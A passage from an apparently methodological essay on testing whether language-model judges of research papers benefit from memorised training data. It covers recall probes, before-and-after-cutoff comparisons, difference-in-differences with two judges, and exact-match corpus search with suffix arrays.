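Identical texts score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. Suppose the original is "we train a small model on web text" and the model writes "we test a large model on text". The longest shared sequence is "we a model on text", which has five words. The score is twice that length divided by the 15 words in the two texts combined, or 0.67, even though the sentences describe different experiments. Longer passages share a smaller proportion of their words, but two unrelated English abstracts will still usually score 0.1 or more, because both contain many words like "the", "of"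 and "we".

A model can also complete a passage correctly because the ending is predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) measured this with the open model OLMo 2 32B and text from Wikipedia. The model reproduced ten-token endings that were not in its training data about 24% as often as endings that were in it. A continuation probe therefore needs a comparison group of similar text that the model can't have seen.

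### The decisions GPT-5.5 claimed to remember

Konan and colleagues probed GPT-5.5 because its training cutoff falls between ICLR's announcements of its 2025 and 2026 decisions. Of the 200 ICLR papers they used, half were accepted and half rejected; 93 were from 2025 and 107 from 2026. They tried five cues on each paper, including one worded as if the model could look up the paper's venue and outcome.

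| Cue | Claimed to remember, 2025 papers | Right when it claimed, 2025 papers | Claimed to remember, 2026 papers | Gap in claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 30% | 79% | 7% | 23 points |
| Title and abstract | 22% | 65% | 4% | 18 points |
| Multiple choice | 33% | 65% | 0% | 33 points |
| First sentence after the abstract | 52% | 54% | 25% | 27 points |
| Wording that implies a lookup | 44% | 51% | 25% | 19 points |

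The 2026 papers are a control. GPT-5.5 may have seen the submissions, but if its stated cutoff is accurate, it can't remember the decisions. It still claimed to remember a quarter of them when Konan and colleagues showed it a sentence or implied that it could look things up. The raw claim rates for 2025 therefore include many false memories, and the number varies with the prompt's wording. Subtracting the 2026 rate gives a better estimate of how many claims come from the training data, and it reduces the differences between the five cues.

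Invented papers can serve the same purpose. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of how reviews change between versions of a model, included 20 made-up titles in its probe. Two of the Claude models it tested recognised none of them.

The accuracy figures need a correction too, because GPT-5.5 tended to answer "accept". Suppose a model claims to remember 100 papers, of which the conference accepted 80. If it answers "accept" for all of them, it will be right 80% of the time without remembering anything. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of correct answers for accepted papers and the share for rejected papers. Here those shares are 100% and 0%, so the balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

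GPT-5.5 output "accept" for 65% of the ICLR papers it claimed to remember. Its balanced accuracy was 44%, which means it output "accept" about 12 percentage points more often for rejected papers than for accepted ones. Konan and colleagues reasonably treat this as chance performance and conclude that the model recognises many papers but doesn't retrieve their decisions.

GPT-5.5's 79% accuracy for 2025 papers when it saw only the title fits this conclusion less well. If a model says "accept" 65% of the time without knowing the outcomes, its expected accuracy is at most 65%, even if every paper was accepted. So either GPT-5.5 said "accept" more often in response to titles, or some of those memories were real. The 79% comes from only about 28 papers, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 90%. A balanced figure for that cue and year would help decide between the two explanations, but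 Konan and colleagues give one only for ICLR as a whole.

The same doubt applies to a second set of papers, which Konan and colleagues collected from arXiv and labelled by checking whether each appeared in a conference's proceedings. For papers from 2024, GPT-5.5 claimed to remember 44% of the decisions when given the title and 73% when given multiple-choice options, and 82% and 78% of those answers were correct. The 2024 decisions had been public the longest when the model's training ended, so they are the ones it is most likely to have learned. Konan and colleagues don't report balanced accuracy for the 2024 decisions.

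In the text probe, GPT-5.5's average ROUGE-L was 0.004 or less in every group of papers, and no abstract reached 0.5. GPT-5.5 probably declined to write anything in nearly every case, because even a made-up but plausible abstract would share enough common words with the original to score far more than 0.004. If so, the low scores are only weak evidence against word-for-word memorisation, because they reflect refusals rather than what the model could have produced.

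### Whether recognition made GPT-5.5 more accurate

If GPT-5.5 did remember some of the decisions, it should have judged the papers it recognised more accurately. Konan and colleagues tested this by comparing papers that GPT-5.5 had claimed to recall under at least one of the five cues with papers it had never claimed to recall. They measured accuracy by how often the model predicted the right decision when it judged the papers in a separate session.

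The ICLR 2025 figures, as mentioned earlier, were 57% for the papers it recognised, of which there were 74, and 70% for the 18 others. Recognition appears to have made it worse by 13 points, but the uncertainty is large. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.57 × 0.43 / 74 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 18) ≈ 0.122

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 24 points, in each direction, so the true effect of recognition could be anywhere from about −37 to +11 points. Most of this uncertainty comes from the group of 18.

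GPT-5.5 would score 11 points higher on papers it recognised if it truly remembered the decisions for a third of them, got 95% of those right, and judged the rest with 62% accuracy, the same as for papers it didn't recognise (0.95 / 3 + 0.62 × 2 / 3 = 0.73). A benefit of that size would matter, but a test with groups of 74 and 18 would detect it only about 15% of the time. The true difference would have to be about 34 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Probing all 339 of the ICLR 2025 papers in the test set would reduce that to about 18 points, assuming GPT-5.5 again recognised four papers in five.

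Combining the years narrows the intervals. Across both years of ICLR, GPT-5.5 was right on 58% of 121 recognised papers and 65% of 78 others, a difference of −7 points (interval about −21 to +7). Across all the arXiv papers, it was right on 67% of 142 recognised papers and 66% of 57 others, a difference of +1 point (about −14 to +16). But most of the added papers are from 2025 and 2026, and GPT-5.5 can't have known the 2026 decisions, so including them also dilutes any effect of real memory. The 2024 arXiv papers would be the best place to look for an effect, but GPT-5.5 claimed to recall 57 of the 63, which leaves six for comparison.

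Counting a paper as recognised if the model recognised it under any of five cues dilutes the effect further, because each cue is another chance for a false claim. The model recognised 44% of the ICLR 2026 papers under at least one cue. Konan and colleagues partly address this by checking whether accuracy rose with the number of cues under which GPT-5.5 recognised a paper. It didn't, which is some evidence against a large benefit.

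In a smaller sample of 50 ICLR papers, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has a cutoff of January 2025, claimed to remember the decision for no more than 4% of the papers in either year under any cue. On the full ICLR test set, it did about as well as GPT-5.5. Gemini's accuracy was 65% and GPT-5.5's was 63% when they saw images of the pages, and 63% and 64% when they saw text. If memory gave GPT-5.5 a big advantage, Gemini would have to be a considerably better judge to match it.

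GPT-5.5 judged papers more accurately when the decision it recalled was correct. These are the papers it is most likely to actually remember, but Konan and colleagues point out that selecting them is circular. A model with no memory would show the same pattern, because it would base both its "recalled" decision and its judgement on the same impression of the paper.

For example, suppose a model forms an impression of each paper that is right 60% of the time. When a researcher asks for its memory of the decision, it repeats the impression 80% of the time and gives the opposite answer otherwise. It does the same, independently, when asked to judge the paper. Its judgement will then be right for 71% of the papers where the "memory" is correct and 36% of the others. A researcher could mistake this 35-point gap for a large effect of memory, even though the model remembers nothing.

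### Probes for results, summaries and text

Other researchers have used probes to check whether memory could explain how well models do on research tasks besides judging papers. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse the data from 180 social science studies. They compared its results with the published ones using Cohen's *d*, which for two groups is the difference between their averages in standard deviations. The model came within 0.05 of the published value in 24% of the 169 studies where it produced a usable estimate. The articles all appeared between 2009 and 2018, so the model could have seen the published results in training.

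For the probe, Holtdirk and colleagues gave the model the reference for each paper and the claim under test, but no data. They asked whether it knew the paper and what the finding, the direction of the effect and the main test statistic were, and told it not to guess. It answered that it knew 14 of the 180 papers. None of the effect sizes it gave was within 0.20 of the published value.

With so few claims, memory could hardly have changed the overall result. Even if the model had remembered all 14 effect sizes perfectly and would otherwise have recovered 24% of them, the earlier formula puts the inflation at 14/180 × (1 − 0.24), or about six percentage points. This assumes that the model reported every memory it used, but the instruction not to guess may have suppressed faint ones. The marking was also strict, since people who know a study well often remember the direction of the result but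 forget the number. Holtdirk and colleagues asked about direction too, but they report results only for the effect sizes.

They also acknowledge that having seen a study might help a model understand the claim or write more suitable code, even if it can't recall the result. This would fit another of their findings, that the model recovered 22% of the effect sizes when it had only the abstract and the data, nearly as many as with the full paper. Memory of the methods could have made up for the missing text, but the claim and the structure of the data may have been enough to suggest the right analysis.

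*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) used a probe to choose its test papers. The study measured how much help a model needs to come up with the idea of a recent paper, which makes sense only if the model hasn't already read it. Each model was given the title, cut at the first colon to remove descriptive subtitles, and asked for the paper's problem, method and findings. A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, compared the answer with a summary of the real paper and scored memorisation from 0 to 100. Because it compared meaning instead of wording, it could detect memories that ROUGE-L would miss.

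To set a threshold, Wen and colleagues ran the probe on 849 popular machine-learning papers with Claude Opus 5. The average score fell from 87.9 for papers from November 2025 to 52.6 for those from December, near the model's cutoff. They excluded any paper on which one of their models scored 80 or more. That left 40 papers for development and 87 for testing, all from March 2026 or later.

The threshold catches obvious recall but would miss partial memories. Opus 5 averaged 23 on the 87 test papers, which is probably about what it can guess from a title, so a score of 70 could mean that it partly remembers the paper. The date limit gives some protection against this. Wen and colleagues report recall scores for Fable 5, but the model that did best under their stricter standard was the later Fable 5.1, which may have had newer training data.

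The scores also depend on how willing a model is to guess. GPT-6 Astra averaged 1.5 on the test papers, compared with 27 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Astra probably declined to answer, since a newer model is unlikely to be that much worse at guessing what a paper is about from its title. If so, a low score is weak evidence that it hadn't seen the paper.

A researcher validating a judge could exclude recognised papers in the same way, but the remaining papers would differ from the original sample. Models recognise well-known papers most easily, so the exclusion would remove many of the most successful ones. The judge might then be less accurate on the rest because it could no longer rely on memory or because the remaining papers were harder to tell apart.

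*AGENTIDEABENCH* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which models propose research ideas and other models grade them. Its tasks are based on recent papers, and Mo and colleagues tested whether models that remembered more of those papers scored higher. They asked 21 models to recite each paper's background and reference list. The average ROUGE-L for the background was 0.014, and in 91% of cases the models answered that they didn't know the paper. Models that could reproduce more of the papers tended to get slightly lower scores for their ideas (a correlation of −0.32). Mo and colleagues conclude that memorisation gave no measurable advantage.

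This supports their conclusion only weakly. The correlation is across models, so it can't show whether a given model did better on the papers it remembered. With 21 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.66 to +0.13. The probe may also have measured how much text the models made up more than how much they remembered. We would expect an average of 0.014 if the models refused 91% of the time, scoring zero, and otherwise made up text that scored about 0.15. The highest score for the lists of references, up to 0.17, came from Mistral 7B, the oldest model in the test, which Mo and colleagues say was making up the references. If old, weak models make up the most text and also propose the worst ideas, the correlation will be negative whether or not memory helps.

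### Memories that a probe can miss

All of these probes depend on whether the model can and will report what it remembers. The false claims about ICLR 2026 show that models report memories they don't have. Models also fail to report real memories, as OLMo 2 did in the LUMOS experiments. *HALLMARK* therefore treats recall from a title as a lower bound on memorisation, and warns that a model's refusal to answer is hard to distinguish from a failure to remember.

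A model's failure to continue a passage from a paper is also poor evidence that the paper wasn't in its training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data, and notes that attempts to extract text don't recover everything a model has memorised.

The result also depends on how hard the researcher tries to elicit a memory. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) distinguishes what a model reproduces in response to ordinary prompts from what it can reproduce. A persistent researcher might extract a memory that would never affect an ordinary score. A probe that gives only the title can also miss a memory that affects the score, since a judge usually sees at least the abstract and often the whole paper, which may trigger more recall.

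Probes may miss recognition that appears when a model reviews a paper. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, probes of Claude Opus 4.6 found no sign that it recognised any of 39 ICLR 2026 papers whose decisions were known. But when the model reviewed the same papers, it said it recognised 11 of them, and it accepted all 11. If it had accepted these at the same rate as papers with the same official outcome that it didn't claim to recognise, it would have accepted about five. At that rate, the chance of it accepting all 11 would be less than 1 in 4,000, assuming the acceptances were independent.

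The model can't simply have been repeating the decisions, because ICLR had rejected three of the 11 papers and another was withdrawn. Perhaps familiarity made the papers seem better, or perhaps the model favored them first and then described them as familiar, just as a well-written paper on a popular topic can feel like one we have read before. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 showed no such link between claimed recognition and acceptance, so the effect may not apply to other models.

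Familiarity could also lower a score. While developing their benchmark, Mo and colleagues rewrote the ideas of landmark papers in the same format as the models' proposals and had models grade them. The landmark ideas averaged 4.78 out of 10, compared with 5.20 for model-generated ideas. Mo and colleagues attribute this to the graders knowing the landmark ideas from training and giving them only about 5 for originality, while a model's fluent recombination of earlier work could get about 8. They then changed the grading instructions in several ways, including supplying earlier papers for comparison, and a different set of award-winning ideas averaged 7.71. Because they changed both the instructions and the papers, it is unclear how much of the original penalty came from recognition.

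If their explanation is right, a grader can lower a score because an idea is familiar, without recalling the paper's text, authors or reception. A recall probe could then find nothing, and the model's written reasons might not mention the paper either. The same problem affects attempts to tell judges to ignore what they know. Finding such an effect requires comparing scores. A recent study of models as referees for finance papers used a recall probe and also compared scores for papers from before and after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

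## Comparing documents from before and after the knowledge cutoff

A judge can't recall a decision made after its training data ended. In a post-cutoff test, researchers therefore use only documents whose outcomes came after the judge's knowledge cutoff. This rules out outcome recall, so the measured accuracy is a fair estimate for new documents of the same kind. In a before/after comparison, they test the judge on documents from both sides of the cutoff and treat a drop in accuracy or average score after the cutoff as the effect of memory.

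A post-cutoff test prevents inflated validation results but doesn't measure how inflated they would have been on older documents. Comparing documents from before and after the cutoff can measure this only if the two sets are otherwise alike. Scores can still be biased in a post-cutoff test because the paper itself may be in the training data.

### Finance papers that journals published after the cutoff

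Finance journals keep their referee reports confidential, but anyone can see which papers they publish. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) used these publication outcomes to test GPT-4o as a referee. They collected papers from the American Finance Association's meeting in January 2024 and from six finance meetings that the National Bureau of Economic Research held that year. They took the PDFs from the conference programmes, which keep the version presented at the meeting, whereas SSRN, a repository where many finance papers circulate, provides only the latest version.

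Lu and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of 1 October 2023, three months before the first meeting. They used a three-sentence prompt to request a referee report, a recommendation, an overall score from 0 to 100, and scores from 0 to 10 for originality, significance, correctness and exposition (how clearly the paper is written). They averaged four runs per paper, then checked whether the paper appeared in one of the three leading finance journals within two years of its meeting. In the main estimate, 18 of the 276 papers did.

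Papers with an overall score one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in one of these journals, a rise of 2.9 percentage points on a base of 6.5%. The odds rose by about 64%. A standard deviation was only 2.4 points, because GPT-4o scored nearly every paper close to 82. The estimate is imprecise because only 18 papers were published. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 5.5 percentage points, a relative rise of 4% to 85%.

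The separate scores differed in how well they predicted publication. In the table, a value of 1 means no relation.

| GPT-4o's score | Odds of publication multiplied by (per standard deviation) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1.64 | 1.09 to 2.46 |
| Correctness | 2.00 | 1.01 to 3.93 |
| Exposition | 1.95 | 1.20 to 3.17 |
| Originality | 0.93 | 0.62 to 1.41 |
| Significance | 0.87 | 0.53 to 1.42 |

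Lu and colleagues conclude that the model can check whether research is right but not whether it matters, but the intervals are too wide for a conclusion that firm. They are consistent with a moderate positive effect of originality, and the difference between correctness and originality falls just short of statistical significance if the two estimates are independent. The same split appeared for GPT-5 and, less clearly, for 41 accounting papers, five of which reached a leading journal. The split is also mildly reassuring about memory, because if GPT-4o had remembered which papers were attracting attention, its significance scores would probably have predicted publication.

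The dates alone don't rule out every leak. The earliest publication in the sample went online on 28 October 2023, less than four weeks after the cutoff, so the journal must have been handling that paper before the cutoff. An author's website could have mentioned that a journal had asked for a revision. Lu and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4o for the publication status of every paper. Given only the title, it said it didn't know for 96% of the papers. Given the title and authors, it said so for 90%.

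The rest of its answers look like guesses. When told who the authors were, GPT-4o said that 10.4% of the unpublished papers had been published, but only 7.4% of those that had appeared in a journal. Lu and colleagues excluded one paper because GPT-4o named its journal and the paper had been under review there before the cutoff. The main result barely changed when they adjusted for the model's claims, using a regression from research on look-ahead bias.

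GPT-4o scored the papers it called published 0.41 standard deviations higher than the rest. Those papers were no more likely to be published, so the gap can't have inflated the validation. The gap could come from score bias, with papers that seemed familiar getting better scores, or from the circularity that Konan and colleagues describe, where a good impression of a paper leads the model both to score it highly and to call it published.

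Lu and colleagues did not test whether earlier drafts of the papers were in the training data. Papers that had circulated for longer were probably also closer to publication, so if familiar text raises scores, GPT-4o's scores would predict publication partly because they reflect how long a draft had been public. Splitting the sample by the date of the first public draft would show whether this happened. The authors' names, which were visible in the PDFs, are less of a concern. Their universities, publication records and editorial posts did not predict publication in this sample, so favouring prestigious names would have done little to improve GPT-4o's predictions.

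GPT-5 posed a harder problem because its cutoff, 30 September 2024, falls within the period when journals were publishing these papers. In Lu and colleagues' recall probe, it named the correct journal for four finance papers. Two of these were submitted or online before the cutoff, so the researchers dropped those two from the main sample for both models. Other papers published before the cutoff stayed in, and GPT-5 may have memorized more than the probe revealed. Dropping every paper whose outcome was public by the cutoff would be safer, but it would leave even fewer than 18 published papers.

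### ICLR submissions decided after the cutoff

In *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, Georgantas (2026) ran a post-cutoff test of AIPR, a commercial manuscript-review service, on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, half of them rejected. AIPR scored a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one about 82% of the time (this measure is called AUROC, and chance is 50%). Georgantas founded and runs AIPR and would benefit from a good result, but registered the analysis plan before comparing any score with an outcome and released the scores and code.

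Memory of the decisions is an unlikely explanation. The documentation for GPT-5.4, the model behind the service, gives a cutoff of 31 August 2025, and ICLR announced its decisions in January 2026. Georgantas also dates the release of the reviews to January, but they went online on 11 November 2025, still well after the cutoff. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a study of how similar reviews have become, used a copy from 21 November.

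This argument has a gap because Georgantas cites a knowledge cutoff only for GPT-5.4, while the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini graded the full set of 300 papers. GPT-5.4 graded 100 of those papers and did slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.87.

AIPR also searches a bibliographic database while checking a paper's references, and after January 2026 such a database could have listed the paper as an ICLR publication. This probably had no effect, because a separate step that reads only the paper produces all the scores except a minor one for citations, which was stuck at the same value for every paper. GPT-5.4 with a one-paragraph prompt and no search reached 0.80.

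The papers themselves are a more realistic concern, since 70 of the 300 had been on arXiv before the cutoff. Removing them left the AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.83, so the agreement with ICLR's decisions didn't depend on papers the model might have read in training. The scores of those 70 papers could still be biased. If familiarity raised them all equally, it would help the accepted ones outscore rejected papers without a preprint, but it would also help the rejected ones outscore accepted papers without a preprint, and the two effects on the AUROC could largely cancel. Comparing the scores of preprinted and other papers with similar reviewer ratings would test for this bias more directly.

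Georgantas acknowledges that a study of past decisions can't rule out indirect familiarity, and that the only way to do so is to grade a future conference's papers before the decisions are made. Georgantas leaves for later work a comparison with ICLR 2025, whose decisions the model could have seen. Without that comparison, the study gives a good estimate of AIPR's accuracy on unseen decisions but doesn't estimate how much more accurate AIPR would have been with help from memory.

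### Why a gap across the cutoff can mislead

In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe a system that writes machine-learning papers and an automated reviewer that grades them. They checked the reviewer against real ICLR decisions. Its balanced accuracy was 69% on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, which the model might have seen in training, and 66% on papers from 2025, after its knowledge cutoff. They conclude that contamination may exist but would have at most a minimal effect.

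The data fit that conclusion but also others. The margins of error are 4 points for the older papers and 3 for the newer ones, so the 3-point drop has an interval of about −2 to +8. Yamada and colleagues also argue that the reviewer still matched human consistency after the cutoff. That supports the 66% for newer papers but doesn't limit how much memory contributed to the 69% for older ones.

The reviewer's F1 score, which combines the share of its acceptances that were right with the share of accepted papers it found, rose from 0.62 on the older papers to 0.67 on the newer ones. The rise came from the mix of papers, because F1 depends on the share of papers in the sample that were accepted, which was about 35% for the older ones and 44% for the newer ones. With the same error rates and 44% accepted, the older papers would have given an F1 of about 0.69, slightly higher than the newer papers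 did.

A researcher can correct for the acceptance rate, but other changes are harder to allow for. ICLR had 2,127 papers with at least three reviews in 2020, according to *Twice-Told Critiques*, while Georgantas counted 13,718 eligible submissions in 2026. The conference also changed the text fields on its review form in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Reviewers now use language models too. Lu and colleagues cite an analysis in which an AI detector classified about 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. If a language model's scores match AI-written reviews more closely than human ones, its accuracy on recent papers will rise, which could hide a loss of accuracy caused by those papers being absent from its training data.

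Differences in file quality can also create a gap between results on older and newer documents. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) tested whether a model, and a separate statistical method, could pick out the main results of mathematics papers. Both did better on papers posted after the model's release, although memory would have favored the earlier ones. The likely reason is that the recent papers were complete source files, which gave more accurate measurements.

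*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) includes human papers as a control. The benchmark tests how well models generate research ideas rather than score documents, but the comparison has the same structure. Models read literature published up to the end of 2025 and write proposals, which the researchers compare with papers from 2026. One model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, has a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, so the researchers split the 2026 papers at that date. The model might have seen the papers from January to March but not those from April to August.

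Zhong and colleagues measured citation matching, which is how closely the proposals' reference lists resemble those of the real papers. Matching was higher after the cutoff in all 16 combinations of research area and method. The human papers also matched one another better in the later period, so Zhong and colleagues attribute the change to the papers rather than the model. The later period also had nearly twice as many papers, which makes a close match easier to find. But the rise among human papers doesn't explain the whole increase. For one method in machine-learning systems, the model's matching rose by 38% and the human papers' by only 13%.

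The results for the ideas themselves give little evidence of memory once they are compared with human papers. The proposals matched papers from before the cutoff more closely in 13 of the 16 combinations, but human papers also matched one another more closely in that period in three of the four areas. Relative to the human level, the proposals matched the earlier papers more closely in only nine of the 16 combinations, about what chance would give.

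### Using two judges with different cutoffs

Research on scoring has no obvious equivalent of those human papers, but a second judge can serve the same purpose. Judge A's cutoff should fall between an older and a newer set of papers, and judge B's cutoff should come before both. Both judges score every paper, and the researcher calculates

effect of exposure = (A on older − A on newer) − (B on older − B on newer)

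In the model of score bias used earlier, the gap between A's scores for older and newer papers is the bias *b* plus any difference in quality. Neither set was in B's training data, so B's gap is only the difference in quality. Subtracting B's gap from A's leaves *b*.

The following scores are invented for illustration, on the REF's four-point scale.

| | Older papers | Newer papers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
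| Judge A (later cutoff) | 3.10 | 2.80 | 0.30 |
| Judge B (earlier cutoff) | 2.70 | 2.55 | 0.15 |

Comparing judge A's average scores for papers from before and after the cutoff would put the bias at 0.30. Judge B also scores the older papers higher, by 0.15, although it hasn't seen them, and subtracting this difference lowers the estimate to 0.15. Judge A gives higher scores overall, but this doesn't affect the estimate because it raises both of A's averages equally.

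*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) compared models with different cutoffs on 74 cases related to ICLR 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had the latest cutoff, agreed most closely with the conference's decisions, and the study notes that this may reflect contamination. The model might also be a better judge. Testing the models on papers too new to be in any of their training data would have helped separate the two explanations, because a better judge should keep its lead on those papers.

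The same calculation works for inflated validation, with accuracy in place of scores. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A judges 72% of the older papers and 62% of the newer ones correctly, while B judges 60% and 58% correctly. The inflation is (72 − 62) − (60 − 58), or 8 points. A study would need about 570 papers from each period for an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point effect if the two judges tend to be right about the same papers (a correlation of 0.5), and twice as many if their errors are unrelated.

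Economists call this approach difference-in-differences. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) used it to estimate how much training on a passage improves a model's ability to predict that passage. Researchers don't yet appear to have applied it to the scores models give papers. Lu and colleagues had two suitable models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, whose cutoffs are a year apart, but they had too few published papers to divide between two periods.

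The estimate assumes that, without exposure, both judges would have had the same gap between older and newer papers. This may not hold, because Judge A's training data also includes later research that built on the older papers. The estimate therefore combines the effect of having seen the papers with the effect of hindsight.

The judges may also have different preferences. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) faced this problem when it compared how well two families of models predicted the same sentences from books. Subtracting one family's result from the other's cancels the difficulty of each sentence, but one family can still predict a certain author or era better for reasons unrelated to whether the text was in its training data. The study therefore compared sentences only with others from the same book. The equivalent for papers would be to compare older and newer ones within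 the same field and conference, in case one judge favours a topic that became popular between the two periods.

Differences in how judges use the scale can also distort the comparison. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* had twenty models rate ICLR 2027 submissions from 1 to 4. On 183 randomly chosen submissions, the share that Claude Opus rated 3 or 4 fell by 52 percentage points between versions 4.6 and 5.5. A constant difference in generosity cancels out, but a judge that gives almost every paper the same rating can't register differences in quality. GPT-6.1 Sol rated 23 of 24 papers a 2. If it served as judge B, its gap would be close to zero, and the calculation would count nearly all of A's gap as bias, including any part caused by a real difference in quality.

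Asking for finer scores helps a model distinguish accepted papers from rejected ones. On ICLR 2026 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49, while its estimates of each paper's percentile among all submissions reached 0.66.

Researchers can check the assumption by repeating the calculation with two sets of papers published after both judges' cutoffs. Neither judge was trained on these papers, so the result should be close to zero. If it isn't, the judges respond differently to newer papers for some reason other than exposure.

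### Preprints, unclear cutoffs and tests that expire

Every method in this section depends on knowing which documents a model has seen, and a paper's official date doesn't reliably show this. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* found matching arXiv versions for 29% of the ICLR 2027 submissions it checked. Human reviewers initially rated those submissions higher, at 2.19 on average compared with 2.01 for the others. Removing preprinted papers from a test therefore makes it less likely that the model has seen the test papers, but also removes some of the stronger ones. Comparing preprinted papers with others from the same year mixes the effect of familiarity with that of quality.

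Filtering out papers that had earlier public versions can work well where most preprints are in one place. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), which tested whether models can identify anonymous authors, collected about 25,000 papers from after its models' cutoff and removed those that matched earlier arXiv preprints. A manual check of 200 of the remaining papers found only one with an older public version that the filter had missed. An arXiv filter would probably miss far more in finance, where drafts circulate on SSRN and personal websites.

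A model's cutoff may be unknown. Zhong and colleagues tested four models released in 2026, but only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had a stated cutoff, so they couldn't split the papers into before and after for the other three. Tests of models' knowledge of news and web pages have shown that stated cutoffs can also be wrong for a particular kind of text. The GPT-4o version in the finance study dates from November 2024, more than a year after its stated cutoff, and the GPT-5.4 version that Georgantas cites dates from March 2026, after the ICLR decisions. Both studies depend on the developer having added no newer material in the later stages of training.

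Errors in the cutoff usually make the effect of memory look smaller. If the model has seen a share *s*₁ of the older documents and *s*₂ of the newer ones, and quality is the same, then

gap in scores = *b* × (*s*₁ − *s*₂)

If 70% of the older documents and 10% of the newer ones are in the training data, the gap between the two groups' scores is only 60% of the true bias. A before/after comparison may therefore find nothing because the cutoff didn't cleanly separate the documents in the training data from the rest.

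Different parts of an outcome also become public at different times. The ICLR 2026 reviews went online in November 2025, before GPT-5.5's cutoff, so the model could have seen the reviewers' ratings, which are a strong clue to the decisions. This slightly weakens the ICLR 2026 papers as a control in Konan and colleagues' recall probes.

Old tests become unusable for newer models. The ICLR 2026 decisions are safe for testing a model with a cutoff of August 2025, but not for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose cutoff came two months after the announcement. The problem is worst in fields where outcomes take a long time. Lu and colleagues had to wait two years for journals to publish the finance papers, and by then GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. Their uncontaminated result is for GPT-4o, since GPT-5's training data may include some of the outcomes.

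Collecting scores before the outcomes exist avoids this problem. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* registered its analysis plans in advance and had the twenty models review ICLR 2027 submissions between 8 and 15 November 2026, with web access turned off. The conference is due to announce its decisions on 16 December, so they could not have been in any model's training data, whatever its real cutoff. Score bias is still possible because some of the submissions were already on arXiv. The result will also apply only to the versions tested, and the large change between versions of Claude Opus suggests that it may not hold for later ones.

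## Searching training corpora and reading token probabilities

A paper's date is only a rough guide to whether a model's training data includes it. The most direct check is to search the training data for the paper, but few developers release that data. When the data isn't available, researchers look at the probabilities the model gives to a text's tokens for signs that it was trained on the text. For most academic papers, these tests do little better than guessing.

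### Models with open training data

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found open data at every stage of training only for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, both from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Other candidates include K2-V2, a model with 70 billion parameters, and Nemotron 3 Nano. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the LLM360 project released all the data for K2-V2, and Nvidia released most of the data for Nemotron 3 Nano. The European Open Source AI Index compares how open the training data is for other models, such as Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative.

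Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* announced five more fully open models on 30 November 2026, with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They are base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions, so they would make poor judges. They could still help researchers study how training on a paper affects a model.

Nobody outside the companies that develop ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can search those models' training data. Most of the scoring models in the REF and ICLR studies are closed in the same way, so a corpus search can't show which documents they were trained on.

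Even with open data, the evaluator needs to know which part the model was trained on. *Olmo 3* used 1.2 million documents from a pool of 28.7 million high-quality science PDFs in a late stage of training. Finding a paper in the pool doesn't show that the model was trained on it at that stage.

### How exact-match search works

Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a search engine that can count a phrase in 1.4 trillion tokens in less than 20 milliseconds on average. It uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. Suppose the whole corpus is "to be or not to be". The sorted list is:

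1. be
2. be or not to be
3. not to be
4. or not to be
5. to be
6. to be or not to be

Every occurrence of a phrase is now in one block. To count "to be", the engine finds the first and last entries that begin with it, which are 5 and 6, so the count is two. It searches by checking the middle of the remaining list and ruling out half each time, so finding a phrase among OLMo 2's 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 42 steps. But the index takes a lot of storage, at 7 bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes for OLMo 2.

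Anyone can search OLMo 2's data and several older open collections through infini-gram's *API Endpoint*. Its list of indexes doesn't include Olmo 3, so an evaluator may have to build an Olmo 3 index from the released data. Users can also search for phrases that occur within 1,000 tokens of each other. An evaluator could check for a paper's outcome as well as the paper itself by searching for its title near the word "retracted".

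The share of a paper's 13-token sequences that turn up in the training data is better evidence that the paper is there than one matching phrase, because papers share stock phrases. An abstract of 200 tokens contains 188 such sequences. If it shares one 30-token sentence with another document in the data, 18 of them will match, or about 10%. Shi and colleagues counted a text as unseen only if the share was below 20%.

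OLMoTrace starts from the model's answer instead. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Keep those made up of the rarest words, about 23 for an answer of 450 tokens.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each one.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by how well they match the prompt and the answer.

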